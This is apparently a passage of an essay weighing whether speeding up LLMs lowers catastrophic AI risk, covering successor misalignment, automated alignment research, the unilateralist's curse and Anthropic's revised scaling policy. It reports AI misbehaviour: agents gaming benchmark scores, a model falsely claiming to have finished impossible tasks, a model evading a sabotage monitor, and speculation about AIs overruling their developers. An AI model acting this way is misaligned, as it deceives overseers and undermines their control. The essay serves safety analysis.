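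His threshold applies to delaying all advanced AI, while the table above covers speeding up only one kind. Someone who thinks a year of preparation is worth 3 points should therefore favour a general delay. If a general delay isn't possible and the contest is close, the same person could still favour advancing LLMs, since a year of preparation would have to be worth 7 points for its loss to cancel the benefit. But if LLMs are probably far ahead or a dead end, the two thresholds are almost equal, and nearly anyone who sees a good case for delay should oppose advancing LLMs.

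A general delay needs cooperation, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no lab can slow down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks AI may be different, because racing could also kill the winner. He imagines two countries that each face a 50% chance of extinction if they win a race to superintelligence, 60% if the other country wins, and 10% if neither races. If the other country is racing, each would rather win. If it isn't, racing raises the chance of extinction by 40 points, so holding back is in each country's own interest. This makes trust much more useful than in a prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation still fails if one country doesn't believe in the danger, because that country will race anyway.

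### Slowing only LLMs

A slowdown that applied only to LLMs would give other approaches time to catch up. We can estimate the effect by reversing the earlier calculation. If LLMs lose a year in a close contest, p falls from 50% to 45% and the total risk rises by 3.75 points. The world also gains about six months of preparation on average, so a full year of preparation would have to reduce the risk by about 8 points to offset that increase. If p is 90%, a year would have to reduce it by only about 1.7 points.

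A pause could mainly affect LLMs without mentioning them. Carlsmith thinks the most promising way to enforce one is through chips and data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with paused leaders in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause because fewer people could run large experiments, though automated research might speed it up. He concludes that a pause of a few years could work but one lasting decades would be very difficult.

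Those figures apply to methods that need a lot of computing power. If brain-like AGI needs as little as Byrnes thinks, limits on data centres would not affect it, even at first. But if a pause on LLMs also slowed research on their rivals, as he now expects, it would set LLMs back less relative to them than the calculation assumes, and the world would gain more time to prepare.

Restraints therefore differ in which research they slow. When Anthropic postpones pretraining, it slows only LLMs. If a company had to wait before using its newest model for capabilities research, that could slow whatever it is building, including a successor to LLMs. Neither restraint would do much to slow a university group that works on new algorithms with older models.

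## Does it matter which comes first if it then builds its successors?

The formula in *When capabilities work is the safe bet* covers only the first superintelligence, but AI development would probably continue after it. Byrnes expects that any LLM-based AGIs would invent a more dangerous kind of AI, and an aligned LLM-based superintelligence, or the people using it, might do the same. In that case, making the first superintelligence LLM-based would only delay the catastrophe.

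One LessWrong commenter calls this "transitive misalignment risk", and compares building LLMs first to a cook dodging a brick, which is necessary but not sufficient for making soup. In another comment that uses the term, the writer accepts that the first human-level AIs may well be LLMs that leave humanity alive, but thinks that imitating people only helps an AI up to human ability, so good behaviour in the first systems is almost no evidence of how their successors will behave.

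One reply was that if developers choose LLMs because LLMs are safe, the LLMs should refuse to build unsafe successors for the same reason. The answer was that LLMs are ahead because they can already use human abilities that other kinds of AI would have to develop from scratch, not because developers choose them for their safety.

### Splitting d_L in two

Let m be the probability that the first LLM-based superintelligence is itself misaligned and causes a catastrophe. Let s be the probability that a successor causes one, given that the first system didn't. Then

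d_L = m + (1 − m)·s

If m is 10% and s is 50%, d_L is 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%. The original formula still works because the definition of d_L already covered successors. It would be a mistake to enter 10% for d_L because LLMs imitate people and write readable plans, since those arguments are mostly about m.

Estimates of s can be much lower than 50%. In 2023 one alignment researcher gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and a 7% chance that those systems wouldn't take over but would build smarter ones that did. That makes s about 8% (7/85). These numbers cover takeover by any kind of AI, and the researcher warned readers not to put much weight on them.

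The chance that an LLM-based AGI designs a non-LLM system as the first superintelligence already lowers p, so it should not count towards s as well.

The danger from a non-LLM superintelligence, d_N, has the same two parts. If the first non-LLM system has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, and s is again 50%, then d_N is 97.5%. The gap between the two kinds is 42.5 points, half of the 85 points it would be if successors posed no danger. In general, if s is the same for both kinds, the gap shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size.

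The table compares three uses of effort on these assumptions, with p at 50% and a total risk of 76.25%.

| Use of effort | Change | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first LLM-based system safer | m falls from 10% to 9% | 0.25 points |
| LLM capabilities work | p rises from 50% to 55% | 2.1 points |
| Making successors safer | s falls from 50% to 45% | 2.4 points |

Capabilities work would save 4.25 points if successors posed no danger. With that danger included, it saves less, but still far more than safety work that helps only the first system. Safety work that cut the whole of d_L by a tenth would save 2.75 points, which is more than capabilities work saves. Capabilities work beats safety work of that kind only if s is below about 43%.

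### Can aligned LLMs align their successors?

Optimists reply that aligned LLMs could solve the problem themselves, with each generation of AI aligning the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a future in which people build a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers, which then deals with the remaining alignment problems.

One LessWrong writer who worked through this plan thinks that some generation of AI will be able to build its successor but not align it. It is easy to check that a system is very capable, for example by asking it to earn a trillion dollars, but much harder to distinguish an aligned system from one that is pretending to be aligned.

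Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each generation has a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic successor, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten generations is about 40%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require a risk of about 1% per generation. If alignment improves along the way, so that the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays just under 10% however long the chain gets.

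### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that speed up the development of their successors could speed up alignment research as much. That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported an experiment on a part of alignment research that is easy to measure.

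The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small LLM for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored that model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and built on each other's code. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

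The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

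For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas, but Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

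Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

Another part of the study is closer to the successor problem. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

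That is encouraging evidence that an LLM can help align a slightly stronger LLM. But the step was small, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The agents trained only LLMs, so the study doesn't show that LLMs could align a non-LLM successor, which is what the objection is about. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

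### Which kind of research speeds up more?

LLMs also speed up the research that would produce a dangerous successor. Suppose that at today's pace people would need 12 years to build one and 10 years to learn how to align it. If LLMs make both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment is still ready first, after 1 year compared with 1.2. If LLMs make alignment research only five times faster, it takes 2 years and comes too late. An equal speedup isn't enough if alignment is already behind. With 15 years of alignment work left, LLMs would have to speed it up at least 1.25 times as much as capabilities research, or somebody would have to delay the successor.

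According to one forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Its writer rated ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up, combining personal judgement with ratings from several chatbots. Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety areas 5.21, with alignment theory lowest of all at 4.04. Safety research did better on one factor because it depends less on computing power, but the difficulty of measuring its results counted heavily against it.

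A commenter disagreed about the long run, arguing that as AIs take on tasks that last weeks, researchers will need weeks to find out whether a new model is better at them, whereas much safety research can use shorter tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may instead improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was quick, but more serious alignment failures may appear only during days of work. Both could be right about different tests, so nobody can yet assume that alignment will keep up.

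### Research that people can't easily check

Even very fast alignment research would not help if its conclusions were wrong and nobody noticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research had no hidden aims.

In one plan, each generation of AI helps to estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming, and developers release the next one if the estimate is low enough. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it a real chance to do catastrophic harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests. They then have to judge what the results imply and how far different results depend on the same assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the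 chance that all ten miss it is less than one in 100,000. If the studies all rely on the same false assumption, that chance could be as high as 30%.

Research done by AI could make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and some of these may be mistakes no human would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Most sciences eventually correct their errors through further experiments, but here people might discover the error only after releasing a misaligned AI.

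Models already misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, in 29% of attempts, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task. Human-led safety testing has failed too. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe misalignment.

The August experiment avoided most of these difficulties because benchmarks determined which methods worked, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could train AIs on research that people can check and hope the AIs take the same care with the rest, or break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Existing methods for the second approach don't deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the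 same assumptions. An aligned LLM would therefore have to be honest about what it didn't know, as well as good at research.

### Would anyone choose to wait?

If an aligned LLM couldn't make a successor safe, it could still advise people not to build one. One LessWrong commenter expects near-future models to give this advice to anyone who asks, because the case for caution is fairly obvious given what is known now. The commenter hopes the advice would spread the view that people should stop, and that the models would also suggest ways to coordinate.

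Advice only works if people take it, and another commenter predicts that Anthropic would retrain a Claude model that refused to work on its successors. A third replies that training couldn't permanently suppress an AI's opposition to a misaligned superintelligence, because such a system would threaten almost any AI's goals too. But an AI with enough influence to overrule its developers could also use that influence for its own ends. This commenter thinks LLMs with broadly human motives would probably do so, and that humanity would lose control of its future anyway.

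The people in charge would also have to stop others from getting AGIs that can improve themselves. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which AGIs reliably do what their owners want. Even there, if nobody intervened, the number of self-improving AGIs could grow until one caused a disaster. The first owners might lack the nerve to intervene even after their AGI had explained the danger. A government would be more likely to act, but doing so could raise the risk of nuclear war.

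Institutions that could enforce a delay, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls "brakes", would make restraint easier. LLMs might help to design them or to monitor compliance. If these institutions already existed when an aligned LLM advised delay, people would be much better able to act on the advice.

### How much time an early LLM would have

Being first has a lasting effect if the first system makes later ones safe or helps people prevent unsafe ones. Either would take time, and a push for LLMs may not provide much. If the push gains LLMs a year relative to non-LLM systems, it changes which comes first only if the non-LLM system would otherwise have won by less than a year. In those cases, the non-LLM system would still arrive less than a year after the LLM-based one, and about six months after it on average, unless someone delays it.

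The value of the push therefore depends on how large s is when a rival is that close. If s is 80% in those cases, the gap between the two kinds of superintelligence falls to 17 points and the push saves 0.85 points instead of 2.1.

Six months might still be enough. A superintelligence could think much faster than people, and might finish in weeks the kind of serial research that Soares expects to take humans decades. It could also persuade the rival project to wait, or help it make its system safe. Six months would be very little time for an LLM only slightly better than human researchers to do any of this.

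## Can capabilities work done for safety reasons be trusted?

Suppose someone works through the whole calculation, including the lost preparation time and the danger from successors, and finds that advancing LLMs reduces the risk. Others might still have good reason not to rely on the result, because the person may have wanted that answer or may be the most optimistic of many people who tried the same calculation.

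### Motivated reasoning

Wishful thinking can easily influence the inputs. With d_N at 95%, the choice between LLM safety work and capabilities work depends on whether d_L is above 47.5%. Nobody has good enough evidence to distinguish 45% from 50%, and researchers have an incentive to choose the answer that leads to a better-paid job. Someone who believes in Scientist AI or any other design could just as easily adjust the same formula to support it.

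Conjecture, a London alignment company, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that investment, publications and prestige all reward capabilities work far more than alignment work. It says that with so many people looking for reasons to advance AI, they will find plausible ones whether or not those reasons are right, and few people have time to find the flaws. Conjecture compares this to hearing someone justify a theft when they will keep the money. Theft may occasionally be necessary, but a merely plausible argument for it shouldn't convince anyone, and Conjecture likewise wants the case for capabilities work to be overwhelming.

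An incentive to reach a favourable verdict can make that verdict much weaker evidence. Suppose a disinterested person would conclude that the work is good 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A listener who thought the work was 50% likely to be good should raise that to 80% after hearing this person's favourable verdict. Someone who wants the job might reach the same verdict 95% of the time if the work is good and 80% of the time if it isn't. Their verdict should move the listener only to about 54%, even if the work is in fact good.

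Self-interest doesn't explain the whole disagreement about AI risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls such explanations "too glib", because many people who worry about superintelligence have given up fortunes to do merely well-paid safety work, and those who dismiss the danger have an even stronger interest in staying alive. He thinks both sides sincerely hold different assumptions. That is a good reason not to accuse people of bad faith, but incentives can affect which assumptions people sincerely hold.

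### A request to stop

In *Request* (2023), a short LessWrong post, Nate Soares called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked the people doing it to stop for now. He thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, but expects it to kill everyone if people build it before they understand what they are doing. He exempted alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect. That exemption doesn't cover someone who advances LLMs to reduce risk, because the advance is the purpose of their work.

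The comments show how hard it is to draw the line. A job-hunter struggling to find a safety job asked about building web pages for OpenAI, working at a weaker AI company, or joining a fund that invests in AI. The answer was to build products with existing models and avoid even routine jobs at companies that advance the frontier. Another commenter thought Soares's exemption gave people a convenient rationalisation for carrying on. Soares accepted that some people would relabel their capabilities research as alignment, but many others weren't claiming to do alignment, and he thought it was worth asking them to stop.

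Others rejected the request itself. One asked what it could achieve when China exists, and another said holding AI back was the antisocial choice because it prolonged human misery. A third thought the aim should be to advance alignment faster than capabilities. That might justify some work that advances both, as long as the belief that it does so didn't come from optimism.

The most practical suggestion came from a commenter who was tired of researchers saying, in effect, "trust me I'm making the right utility calculations". They proposed measuring a model's safety and general ability before and after a change, to see whether only safety improved. This could work for a better defence against jailbreaks, but it can't justify LLM capabilities work, which is meant to improve general ability. An equivalent test for that work would have to measure how much it had held back a non-LLM rival. If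 no rival appears, that could be because the work succeeded or because there was never going to be one, so someone who wrongly believes the work is helping could go on for years without finding out.

### The most optimistic person decides

People can also do harm when their motives are good and their judgement is unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone. Everyone wants what is best for the world, but the action is in fact harmful. If each of N people has an independent probability e of wrongly judging it to be good, the probability that at least one of them acts is

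1 − (1 − e)^N

If ten people each have a 20% chance of wrongly favouring the action, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A majority of the same ten would wrongly favour it less than 1% of the time, but any one of them can act without the others' agreement.

One of their historical examples resembles the argument for advancing LLMs. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb, and he left the Manhattan Project. Someone who advances LLMs to get ahead of a worse rival could make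 both mistakes, by setting d_N or the rival's chances too high and d_L too low.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning, or follow a law or a vote even when they disagree with it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines the following year. People who can't communicate can require a higher estimated benefit before they act. In one version of the model, with four people, each should act only if they estimate that the action's benefits exceed its harms by at least the size of a typical error.

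*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, explains why a careful person would hold back from acting alone. Their choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the action to be harmful. But if everyone always held back, their inaction would not be evidence of what they thought. The post's solution is for each person who favours the action to take it with some small probability, which is about 15% for fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time. On those assumptions, a harmful action goes ahead about 99% of the time if everyone follows their own judgement, 43% if they use the solution, and 2% if they vote.

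### Does the curse apply to work that thousands already do?

In the model, one person acting is enough to produce the full effect, and a second adds nothing. Most LLM research is different, because perhaps 20,000 people already do it and one more speeds it up slightly. Suppose 1,000 safety-minded researchers consider joining them, and 20% wrongly conclude that this would help when it would do harm. On the assumptions used earlier for a single researcher, the 200 who join would bring an LLM-based superintelligence about 18 days closer. That is harmful, but the most optimistic researcher doesn't determine the outcome alone.

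The curse applies much better to steps that one person or company can take on everybody's behalf, such as publishing a method for continual learning or releasing the parameters of a powerful model. Several people may already have had the same idea and kept quiet, as Rotblat did at first, and an outsider can't count them. Capabilities work has the largest effect when it produces a discovery that others would have missed for years, so the "super genius", for whom the calculation looks best, also has the most reason to worry about the curse.

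*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have usually done good, and cites Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that society already discourages dissent in many ways and that a general rule of conformity would add to them. It recommends that people who oppose an action argue from the specific harm the action would do. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that such a rule would have improved history, though they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One commenter replied that mistakes used to be survivable. If the inventor of the machine gun had refrained, somebody else would have invented it a little later, but a new technology could now end everything.

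The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Safety-minded researchers read the same forums, and ten of them could easily rely on the same faulty argument. If they did, the chance that anyone acts might be closer to 20% than 89%. But if one of them acted, all ten would, and a vote among them wouldn't help.

### What the laboratories promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to make advanced AI safe, and both build some of the world's most powerful models. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

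Anthropic's reasoning is similar. In his second essay on pacing AI, Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on its builders' choices, so a careful company could make the world safer than it would be without that company. For example, he says that when people accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

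Both companies' arguments are about who builds AI, whereas the argument for LLMs depends on which kind of AI gets built. Anthropic could give the same justification if it switched to a non-LLM system. In the formula, a company that sets a good example lowers the danger from whichever kind of AI it and its imitators build, and it can do this without raising p. The companies' record is therefore weak evidence on whether LLMs are the safer technology, and better evidence of what happens to safety commitments under commercial pressure.

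Anthropic's best-known commitment was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models outgrow its ability to provide those safeguards.

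Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Under that rule, the least cautious developer can set the standard for the others, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

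In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the capability levels had turned out to be much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had done little, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals and adds regular risk reports.

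### Was the change a betrayal?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He helped invent such policies in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal. The original proposal suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals kept going, but a company that used it would have to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next capability levels within two years. Karnofsky thought that meeting the security requirements for those levels in time could mean pausing for years while others carried on.

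He accepts that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argues that a rigid promise can also lead a company to do the wrong thing, or to obey the promise's wording while ignoring its purpose. He also felt that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. This could happen because staff have a strong reason not to find a danger if finding it would halt the company.

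In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release models whenever it is satisfied with its own arguments. He adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Greenblatt had objected to another change, which Anthropic defended by saying that certain dangers from its models didn't depend on anyone stealing them. He replied in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that a less careful group could steal a model for other reasons, and that the model might then spread widely.

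Karnofsky credits the old policy with protections against jailbreaks that Anthropic would not otherwise have built, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some of the new public goals have worked too. Anthropic met one of them, for an automated system that finds jailbreaks, in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Although it had dropped its pledge to pause, the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

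So Anthropic still restrains itself, but when and how it chooses. The February change matters more than the later pause for anyone deciding whether to trust a promise to stop. The pledge was meant to bind the company when stopping would hurt its interests, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached. Karnofsky may be right that stopping while others continued would have been a mistake. Even so, a researcher who joins a laboratory intending to leave if the work becomes dangerous should expect to hear similar arguments then.

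### Refusing is also a choice

If LLMs are much safer and a rival is close behind, people who refuse to advance them make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom and colleagues also apply their warning to refusals. When an action needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic person decides, as when one permanent member vetoes a UN Security Council resolution.

A researcher who declines to work on LLMs has no such veto, because thousands of others carry on. The researcher can do safety work instead, which in the earlier estimate reduced risk by about as much per person as LLM work. Carlsmith discusses the same choice for a whole company, which he calls "dropping out of the race". The remaining companies would still be dangerous, but the one that left could put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. Its departure would also slightly reduce the pressure on the others.

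Motivated reasoning and the curse are reasons to distrust a judgement that nobody else has checked, but they don't make the argument for LLMs false. Whether a non-LLM superintelligence would be more than twice as dangerous doesn't depend on who profits from the answer. Both concerns matter less if people without a stake in the answer reach the same conclusion, but so far such people have given the argument little support. Byrnes thinks non-LLM superintelligence would be far more dangerous but still opposes building AGI from LLMs, and Christiano called speeding up the agents he considered safe an "unleveraged" way to improve safety.

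### What a commitment would contain

Someone who still wants to advance LLMs could write down in advance what would make them stop. They would first have to specify what kind of work they plan to do. "LLM capabilities" is too broad, because work that makes RL-heavy systems more likely can increase the total risk even if it raises p. A narrower commitment might cover only work on agents whose reasoning people can follow, and exclude training methods that reward only results.

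The commitment would also need to specify what evidence would end the work. The following examples give one limit for each of the argument's four assumptions, using thresholds from the earlier calculations where available.

| Assumption | Evidence that would end the work |
|---|---|
| LLMs are safer | Monitors miss more than half of the sabotage that testers plant in a new model |
| A rival could arrive first | Reviewers put the chance of a close contest below 27% |
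| The work changes which comes first | Developers of non-LLM systems gain as much time from it as LLM developers do |
| The gain outweighs the lost time | Reviewers judge that a year of preparation is worth more than 7 percentage points |

Only the first limit is easy to measure, and a developer might already have crossed it, given how much one monitor missed when GPT-6 Astra was instructed to evade it. The other limits depend on judgement, and Anthropic's experience suggests the evidence will often be unclear. A useful commitment would therefore specify what happens in that case. It could set a date on which the work ends unless reviewers agree to renew it, so that uncertainty counts in favour of stopping. It should also specify whether a rival's progress would change any of the limits.

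Anthropic's new policy gives a fairly good description of suitable reviewers. They should know AI safety research well, have reasons to be honest about the company, and have no major conflicts of interest. They would see the company's risk report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the policy requires a review only in certain circumstances. For the LLM argument, the reviewers should also include people who could have done the work and chose not to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those still able to act may leave these people out.

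A company can abandon a voluntary commitment, although doing so in public has a downside. Carlsmith wants a law that forbids companies from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. He thinks their safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The certifier could examine the system a company wanted to build, but it would have much more trouble checking a claim that building the system would keep something worse from arriving first.
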